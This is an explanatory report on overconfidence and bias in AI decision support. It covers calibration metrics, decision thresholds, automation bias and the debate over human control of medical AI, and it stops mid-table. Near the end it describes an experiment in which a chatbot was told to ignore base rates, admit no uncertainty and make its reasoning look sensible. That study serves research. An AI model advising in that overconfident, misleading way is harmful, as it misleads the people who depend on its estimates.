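# Overconfidence and bias in AI decision support: how far they limit its use in high-stakes judgement, and what reduces them

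## What overconfidence and bias are, and how they are measured

AI decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, probability or explanation to use in making a decision. Much of it now runs on language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and answer in words, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that takes yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. Several copies of a language model search the news separately, and each produces a probability. Another copy looks into their disagreements before the system returns a single probability. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), includes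 many examples, among them a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, for a clinician to consider. In finance, the Bridgewater group asked OpenAI's model o3 whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the coming month. It gave a probability of 60%, which an investor could use in deciding whether to buy.

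An overconfident AI system states more confidence than its accuracy warrants, and a biased one errs systematically, in one direction or against one group of people. These faults are harder to deal with than ordinary mistakes because a single answer seldom reveals them. Some people conclude that AI advice must stay subordinate to human judgement, others that it helps despite its errors, and others that developers can correct the errors. They disagree partly about the facts, and the findings depend on how researchers measure the two faults.

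### Calibration and overconfidence

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Overconfidence, in the definition that Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrow from psychology, is the difference between two averages over a set of questions, when that difference is positive:

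overconfidence = average stated confidence − average accuracy

In their own tests of eleven models, the averages were 88% and 79%. When answers are ranges, such as a price between 90 and 110, overconfidence means the ranges contain the true value too rarely.

Average overconfidence can be zero even when a model's confidence is badly off, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model answers 50 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then answers another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 80% right. Its average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so its overconfidence by the formula is zero, even though its confidence is off by 20 percentage points in each group. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a forecasting model, which tended to be overconfident on questions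 from the betting market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the data service DBnomics.

Expected calibration error (ECE) catches the problem. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

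Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. In the example, each bin is off by 20 percentage points, so ECE is 0.20. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, which separates claims of certainty from the rest. Because ECE ignores the sign of each bin's error, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the paper also reports overconfidence.

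Hedging is the opposite error, giving probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence warrants. Alur and colleagues describe it as giving 60% when the true probability is 85%. One of their examples, the swimming question, shows a small hedge. In its written reasoning, o3 estimated a better than 99% chance that the record would survive any given week, listed some unlikely ways it might fall, and then cut its answer from 98% to 97%, saying that this was a hedge. Their other example, the bond question, is weaker. The index did rise, but the model had information that it had risen in about 61% of past months, and one rise cannot show that a forecast of 60% was too low.

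### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Good calibration does not always help a user decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but because every answer has the same score, a person with time to check only twenty of a hundred answers cannot use the scores to pick the ones most likely to be wrong.

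The missing quality is discrimination, which here means how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level, not unfair treatment. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance, which is what the model that always states 60% would score.

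Yona and colleagues also simulated a less extreme model, wrong on 25% of questions, with good calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. That model could cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence was low, but it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it would still have to withhold about 28%. That share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher. The simulation was fitted to one published calibration curve, so the exact percentages would change with a different distribution of confidence.

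A model can also be badly overconfident even when its stated confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates this with a two-answer example. A model that states 99% confidence in every right answer and 97% in every wrong one, but is right only half the time, has both properties.

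This second model is much better, because anyone with a record of its past answers could learn that 97% means "wrong" and relabel accordingly. Relabelling a constant 60% cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting a model's stated probabilities using its record of hits and misses is called recalibration. More generally, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the curve behind AUROC does not change when someone stretches or squeezes the probabilities while keeping their order. Such an adjustment can correct calibration without changing discrimination.

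### Scoring probabilities honestly

The Brier score covers both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a language model's confidence in its own answer, y is 1 when the answer is correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the score this way alongside ECE. The Brier score is calculated for each answer rather than for bins of answers, as ECE is.

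The squaring is there for a reason. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The penalty to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is uniquely best. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper.

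A rule that penalises the plain gap between p and y, without squaring it, rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but reporting 100% lowers it to 0.30. Under the Brier score, reporting 100% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) applies the argument to AI, where training a model with a proper rule gives it an incentive to state the real probability that its answer is right. Counting right and wrong calls gives no such incentive, since 51% and 99% then get the same score.

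Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency, so the constant-60% model gets 0 − 0 + 0.24. The split is useful because models with the same calibration can differ widely in the middle term, discrimination, which is also called resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of reading a model's confidence: its stated confidence, the consensus among its answers, and its internal activity. ECE was nearly the same for all three (0.036, 0.043 and 0.037), and the differences were within chance. But consensus had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The three signals did not cover quite the same questions, which is some reason for caution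 about the size of the gap.

The Brier score can also be used to check for hedging, where forecasts sit too close to 50%. If they do, moving them all away from 50% should lower the score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested this on averaged forecasts from language models, using a fixed formula that turns 60% into about 67%. The score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Hedging therefore varies by system and question, and a correction that assumes it can make forecasts less accurate.

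The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. It equals −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. In a comparison of solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues reproduce, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite logarithmic score. The evaluator must choose how heavily to penalise a false claim of certainty.

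### When overconfidence changes a decision

None of these scores measures the loss an error causes. Suppose an AI reads scans and gives each scan in a group a 95% chance of being clear, but only 80% of them are. The AI is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A follow-up test catches every case and counts as a loss of 1 unit. A missed disease counts as a loss of 10 units, and for simplicity a disease that the test catches adds no further loss.

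The average loss per patient is 10 × p if the doctor skips the test, where p is the chance of disease, and 1 if the doctor tests. The two are equal at p = 10%, which is the decision threshold, or the probability above which acting has a lower average loss than not acting. The AI's estimate of 5% is below the threshold, so a doctor who relies on it skips the test and expects to lose 0.5 per patient. The true chance is 20%, so the actual average loss is 2 per patient, twice the loss from testing everyone.

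Now let a missed disease cost 4 instead of 10.

| | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for testing | 10% | 25% |
| Cost of skipping, at the stated 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost of skipping, at the true 20% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of testing | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice on the stated figure | skip | skip |
| Best choice on the true figure | test | skip |

Overconfidence does harm when it moves a probability across a decision threshold. If an AI states a 5% risk when the true risk is 20%, and the threshold for testing is 25%, the error does no harm because both figures are below the threshold. Hedging can also do harm. If the AI states a 15% risk when the true risk is 3%, and the threshold lies between the two, patients would be sent for an unnecessary test.

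Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the general formula for the threshold in *The threshold model revisited* as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of acting when the disease is present and H is the net harm of acting when it is absent. In the scan example, B is 10 − 1 = 9 and H is 1, so the threshold is 10%. With the less harmful miss, B is 3 and the threshold is 25%. The formula also handles losses that the example leaves out. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives even a detected disease a loss of 15, compared with 5 for an unneeded intervention and 95 for an undetected disease. B is then 80 and H is 5, so the threshold is just under 6%. The overconfident estimate of 5% would still fall below this threshold, by less than one percentage point.

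Diagnostic tests miss cases and carry risks, and a doctor can often treat without testing. For this situation, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. If overconfidence pushes the doctor's estimate past either threshold, the patient misses the test that might have exposed the mistake.

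Discrimination also affects the cost in this example. If the corrected AI states a 20% chance of disease for every patient, the doctor tests everyone at a cost of 1 each. Suppose the AI could instead sort the patients into two equal groups, with a 2% chance of disease in one and 38% in the other. Both versions are calibrated, but with the second the doctor tests only the higher-risk group. The average cost falls to 0.6 per patient, because it is 0.2 in the untested group and 1 in the tested group.

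Few developers know the decision thresholds of everyone who will use their product. For those who don't, the Brier score is a reasonable summary because, as Dimitriadis and colleagues show, it equals the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. A hospital that knows its own threshold is 10%, for example, can prefer a model with a worse Brier score if that model errs less around 10%.

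### Reasoning bias, group bias and random error

A language model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Alur and colleagues found that single forecasts were unstable: one run missed a key piece of news, another used a wrong base rate, and another was an outlier. This is random error, and averaging many runs reduces it. Bias here means error that remains after averaging. Hedging is an example, because the runs err in the same direction, and the Bridgewater system applies a separate statistical correction for it.

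Reasoning bias is a systematic error of inference, such as ignoring base rates. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 9% of healthy people, a positive result means about a 9% chance of disease. A system that regularly answered 90% would be ignoring how rare the disease is. Another form of bias, familiar from investing, is extending recent trends too far. A wrong base rate that appears in only one run out of ten is random error, but it is a bias if it appears in all ten.

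Group bias means recommendations that differ by sex, race, income or another trait that should not affect them. Suppose men and women at a clinic both have a 12% chance of disease, but an AI estimates 16% for the men and 8% for the women. If there are equal numbers of each, its average estimate is correct and its overconfidence is zero. But if patients get a follow-up test when their estimated risk is above 10%, only the men get it. Whether a trait should count depends on the question. For example, sex is legitimate evidence in one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, which asks models to estimate a person's age at death from their age and sex.

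A model can also disadvantage a group by giving it less reliable confidence figures rather than worse recommendations. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) proposes a test for this between English and African languages. A model may do worse in one language only because the questions are harder for it there, so the method first sorts questions by difficulty into ten classes of equal size and compares AUROC within each class. The method also measures the largest share of questions the model can answer in a given language without exceeding its English error rate, when it skips the questions where it is least confident.

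### Automation bias

Automation bias is the user's error of accepting a machine's recommendation without the scrutiny it needs. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, also names automation bias, and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output.

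Automation bias and overconfidence are easy to confuse when a decision goes wrong. If a doctor has only the AI's estimate of a 5% chance of disease and skips the follow-up test because of it, the decision is sound but the estimate is wrong. If the doctor also had the scan on screen, with a visible shadow, and didn't look because the software had called it clear, automation bias contributed to the mistake too. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to do a second reading, the second reading is worth doing whenever the chance of error is above 10%. An overconfident system understates that chance, which can lead users to skip checks they should make. The FDA says automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to weigh other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption from medical-device regulation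 that the FDA describes for other decision support.

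## The case for keeping AI advice subordinate to human judgement

People who hold this view accept that AI can inform a decision, but they want a qualified person to make it. Two American doctors' organisations, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians (ACP), have set out this position in detail. Some researchers support it by arguing that the models have no awareness of their own limits.

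### What the holders of this view say

According to the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), individual tasks will change as technology advances, but patients will still rely on doctors for the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AMA delegates voted in June 2026 to press for laws requiring autonomous AI that diagnoses, prescribes or manages care to work "at the direction of the treating physician". Utah was already running a pilot of autonomous prescribing.

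*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the AMA's standing policy, which defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. This definition excludes a supervisor who can only approve what the software suggests. Under the policy, the greater the potential harm to the patient, the earlier the physician's judgement should come in.

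The American College of Physicians (ACP) holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision-making. Writing for the ACP in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024) concede that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians, but they warn that incomplete or flawed data can produce flawed advice that misleads doctors. They also warn that too much scepticism could deny patients a real benefit. A second ACP paper, from 2026, allows some autonomous AI. According to the summary in epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), such use should be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always leave a way to bring in a clinician.

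Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models have no metacognition, meaning awareness of what one knows and how well. They say that doubt prompts people to double-check, while models have "forced confidence and hallucination" in its place. They also argue that larger models become more fluent without gaining metacognition.

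Test results fit the weak form better. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared 18 models with three groups of people and found that the models tended to lag in metacognition, not that they had none. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, even with special prompts, which assumes they have some to express. The case for human control needs only the weak form, because a model's uncertainty cannot help users if the model doesn't express it.

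### Confidence as a signal for checking

Suppose a doctor has 100 AI readings to approve and time to recheck 20 of them. The AI got 10 wrong, and a recheck always finds the error. How many errors the doctor finds depends on how well the AI distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

| AI's confidence | Errors found in 20 checks | Error rate in the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for right and wrong answers | 2, on average | 10% |
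| Somewhat lower for wrong answers | 5 | 6.25% |
| Always lower for wrong answers | 10 | 0% |

The top row matches the earlier example of a model with the same confidence in every answer. Some medical models come close to this pattern. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a model predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage had an average confidence of about 74 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong.

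The same study also supports the objection that a model's confidence can be useful. The model's high-confidence predictions were wrong less often than the rest, so its confidence carried some information. In the table's middle row, where confidence also carries some information, the doctor finds more than twice as many errors for the same work.

The signal may still be too weak for high-stakes decisions. If missing an error is twenty times as bad as doing a check, a reading is worth checking when its chance of error is above 5%. In the middle row, 6.25% of the 80 unchecked readings are wrong, so the doctor should check those too. The signal then only helps the doctor decide which readings to check first.

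Software could instead show the doctor how much a model's repeated answers agree, which was a better signal than the model's stated confidence in the comparison described earlier. This first argument therefore counts against relying on today's confidence figures, and better figures would weaken it.

### One model, the same error for everyone

Suppose five doctors each get 20% of cases wrong, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

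10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five doctors are each wrong in 20% of cases, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong in about 6% of cases. An AI model that is wrong in 10% of cases makes half as many errors as any one of these doctors, but more than their majority vote does. If all five pass on the model's answer, their vote is wrong in 10% of cases, because they all make the same mistakes.

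Kleinberg and Raghavan made the general argument in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

But patients rarely see five independent doctors. A patient who sees only one faces a 20% chance of error and would do better with the model. Even a majority vote of three doctors would be wrong in 10.4% of cases, slightly more often than the model.

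Defenders can reply that a second opinion helps even without a majority vote. On a yes-or-no question, two independent doctors are both wrong in only 4% of cases. In another 32%, exactly one is wrong, and their disagreement is a reason to look again. A doctor and the model, judging separately, do better because both are wrong in only 2% of cases and they disagree in 26%.

This reply supports keeping the doctor's judgement independent of the AI's, which the ACP also asks for, but it does not show that the doctor should have the last word. In the example, the model is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, so a doctor who always overruled it would do more harm than good.

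An AI can also easily lose its independence from the person it advises. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first. When the clinician went first and the AI could see the answers, the figure was 48%. A doctor could easily have mistaken this agreement for independent confirmation.

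Doctors' errors are not fully independent either, since they learn from similar textbooks and a misleading scan can fool them all. Suppose that in a share c of cases all five doctors judge alike, and in the rest they judge independently. The majority is then wrong in this share of cases:

c × 20% + (1 − c) × 5.8%

The error rate of the majority of five doctors reaches 10%, the same as the model's, when c is about 0.3. In this simple set-up, c is also the correlation between any two doctors' errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If doctors' errors are similarly correlated, the majority would be wrong in roughly 7% to 10% of cases, and at the upper end it would be no more accurate than the model.

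Using models from different companies may not restore much independence. Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The comparison with people is rough, because Spiro defined error as the stated probability minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even though they share no specific mistake.

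Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so it may grow as models improve.

Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. The 33% figure assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting. If one option is a natural mistake, people working alone would often choose it too. A fairer test would compare models with people on the same questions.

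Shared errors matter most when a person's alternatives all depend on similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers hiring for the same job from the same applicants. Each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of the 20% were rejected in error. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject cannot count on another employer to catch the mistake.

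The models' errors do harm only if users adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT launched and found no significant effect. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and the site's forecasters are unusually skilled, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen in a busy clinic.

### Who answers for the decision

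The third argument, accountability, would apply even to a very accurate model. Someone harmed by a decision can ask the person who made it for reasons and hold that person to account. The ACP's 2026 paper argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients or come to appreciate their values over time, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools* reports that the AMA wants clinical AI to come with explanations that doctors can interpret and act on. The AMA also wants health insurers to give patients and doctors the clinical logic and evidence behind any refusal of payment made using AI.

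One objection is that a company can answer for a decision too. The AMA's own policy, as Tyroch reprints it, says developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. The policy would also excuse doctors who had no reason to know of concerns about an AI tool's safety, so a careful doctor misled by a hidden fault would make the final decision but not bear the liability. But an expert interviewed for *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education* said that any harm "remains the physician's responsibility".

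But liability usually means payment after the harm, and a patient may want reasons beforehand and a chance to change the outcome. Providing these takes someone who knows enough to judge the case and has the authority to decide it differently. This is also why the AMA insists on a physician who could do the work without the AI, because someone who could not would have little to add to the software's own explanation.

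This reply justifies less than full human control. A patient could get reasons and a fresh decision from a doctor who reviews cases on request, and AMA policy already calls for such reviews. Human control over every decision may also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, a doctor who ignored the model would make 10 more errors per 100 patients than the model alone. A real doctor would take some of its advice, so the difference would probably be smaller. But people who argue from responsibility need to say how many extra errors they would accept for it.

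### What would refute the view

The first argument would fail if a model's confidence were reliable. The test is to sort the model's answers on new patients by confidence and count the errors among the answers a doctor would have left unchecked. If missing an error is twenty times as bad as making a check, leaving those answers unchecked is justified only if fewer than 5% of them are wrong. The result would have to hold at the hospital that uses the model, since its patients may differ from those in the developer's tests.

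Evidence that human control adds nothing would weaken this case more. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who try to correct it are likely to make the results worse. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a financial interest, since one runs the AI health company Curai Health and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI.

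A trial could settle this question for a given task by randomly assigning real cases either to the AI alone or to a doctor who sees its advice and has the final say. The researchers would need to count the AI errors that doctors corrected and the right answers they overruled. In the earlier example, the model is wrong in 8 of every 26 disagreements, so giving doctors the final say improves accuracy only if they correct more errors in those 8 cases than they introduce in the other 18.

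Even if a trial clearly favoured the AI, the argument from responsibility would still hold until someone else could explain the decision and change it. The ACP's exception for simple, low-risk decisions is one arrangement that meets this condition, because a clinician is available. A good trial result would be a reason to extend the exception to riskier decisions.

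## The case that flawed AI advice still improves on unaided judgement

People who take this view accept that AI advice can be overconfident and biased, but argue that people deciding alone have the same faults. Finance executives, for example, tend to give ranges for future returns that are far too narrow. AI advice should therefore be compared with the decision people would make without it, not with a perfect one. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) applies this standard to policy. A randomised trial may be the best evidence of a policy's effects, but decision-makers often have no trial to consult, and then an AI forecast only needs to improve on a human one.

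Advice can help even when the adviser is less accurate than the person receiving it. Suppose an analyst's estimates typically miss by 10 and an AI's by 15, where the typical miss is the square root of the average squared error. If their errors are unrelated and the analyst takes the average of the two estimates, some of the errors cancel:

typical error of the average = ½ × √(10² + 15²) ≈ 9.0

If an analyst's estimates typically miss by 10 and the AI's by 15, averaging the two improves on the analyst's own estimates, provided their errors are uncorrelated. This would hold for any typical AI error below √3 times the analyst's, or about 17. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the average typically misses by 10.9, and the analyst would do better to ignore the AI.

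### Statistical rules against expert judgement

The research behind this view predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing predictions about people made by informal human judgement with those made by a fixed procedure, such as an equation. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls these the clinical and mechanical methods.

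*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below 5.

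Burgess also compared a simple cutoff of ten points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The rule's predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. For each type of prediction, the rule did about as well as whichever psychiatrist was more accurate. It also covered every man, while the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

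Later reviews found much the same. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's account, the review covered 136 predictions. The mechanical method was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in under 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 predictions in 2006 and found statistical methods better in 52% and clinical judgement better in 10%.

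Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition when people judge predictions by average accuracy. Suppose 100 men have identical records and 70 of them will reoffend. A rule that predicts reoffending for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who picks out 70 of the men as likely reoffenders, using only the record, is right about 58 times. To beat the rule, the psychiatrist needs information that the record lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a clinician can see that the professor has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often their exceptions turned out to be right.

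This tradition only partly supports advice from language models. Meehl confined his claim to questions with a few possible answers and left open-ended ones to clinicians. He also compared people with rules based on past outcomes. A language model's advice on a parole case need not come from a tally of past outcomes, so its accuracy has to be shown separately.

Rules also do well because they give the same answer to the same facts, while a person may not. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes this point about business forecasts, but adds that using AI instead of people replaces errors that vary between individuals with the model's systematic errors. Language models are not fully consistent, as the Bridgewater forecasts showed, so users get the full benefit of consistency only by averaging several runs.

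### The claim that AI alone will do better

Emanuel and his co-authors in JAMA expect AI alone to outdo doctors who use it, a stronger claim than that AI advice helps doctors. They predict that autonomous AI will probably be ready for real medical tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

The essay's evidence covers five tasks, from taking a patient's history to managing chronic disease. In one study that Medical Economics describes, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine doctors, working on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. In another study, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for doctors using the same model, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The second comparison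 matters more to the essay's argument because the doctors had the AI's help and still scored lower than the AI alone.

Emanuel explained the reasoning in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. The more accurate an AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. Suppose a doctor catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI's error rate is e, the doctor's review reduces errors overall only if

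share of right answers overruled < ½ × e / (1 − e)

| AI's error rate | Share of right answers the doctor can overrule before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6%, or 1 in 18 |
| 1% | 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, but doctors might also overrule an AI less often as it improves. The essay answers that people distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find this, and the effect is strongest among experts. The essay adds that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill to catch its errors, and it cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person to a more accurate AI made results worse.

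The paper acknowledges other limits besides its reliance on simulated cases. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and notes that doctors still matched or exceeded AI in a few recent studies, for example in diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat.

The authors' choice of evidence is also open to criticism. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but their own comparison of 92% with 76% comes from GPT-4, which is also old. In another study they cite, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors normally have all three, so the study overstates the system's advantage over ordinary practice.

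Better scores may also fail to make patients healthier. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial tested doctors with AI, not AI alone, so it doesn't directly contradict the essay. But it does show why studies that score only a diagnosis or a plan cannot establish whether patients benefit.

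Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler answered some of this criticism in a reply that the physician Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. The doctors could see the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse. This answers the complaint that AI succeeds only on tidy written cases, although the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations.

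The reply also returns to comparing AI with unaided doctors. It says that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions get drugs that specialists consider unsuitable for them. These figures show that care without AI is far from safe, but not how many of the same errors an AI would make. Emanuel also conceded to Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose. Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has the relevant facts, but says the authors undervalue what else doctors do for patients.

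Three of the essay's four authors have commercial interests. Two have stakes in AI companies. The third, Emanuel, is a partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic. These interests are a reason to check the essay's selection of studies, which is its weakest part, but they don't affect the arithmetic of overruling.

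### An experiment with a deliberately overconfident assistant

The studies in the JAMA essay mostly test AI at its best. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested deliberately bad advice. In November 2023 they asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers for the end of the following month, such as the exchange rate of the rouble. Each person had to consult a chatbot at least once and could use it as often as they liked.

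The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. Two of them, a careful assistant and an overconfident one, ran on OpenAI's newly released GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers instructed the careful assistant to act as a superforecaster, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. It was to start from base rates (how often similar events had happened), weigh the evidence on both sides, and give a range as well as a best estimate. They instructed the overconfident assistant to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and make its reasoning look sensible. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

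The researchers also asked the two assistants the six questions directly. The table gives the assistants' errors as percentages of the true value, but the users' average errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors on each question.

| Question | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant | Control users | Careful assistant's users | Overconfident assistant's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
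| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
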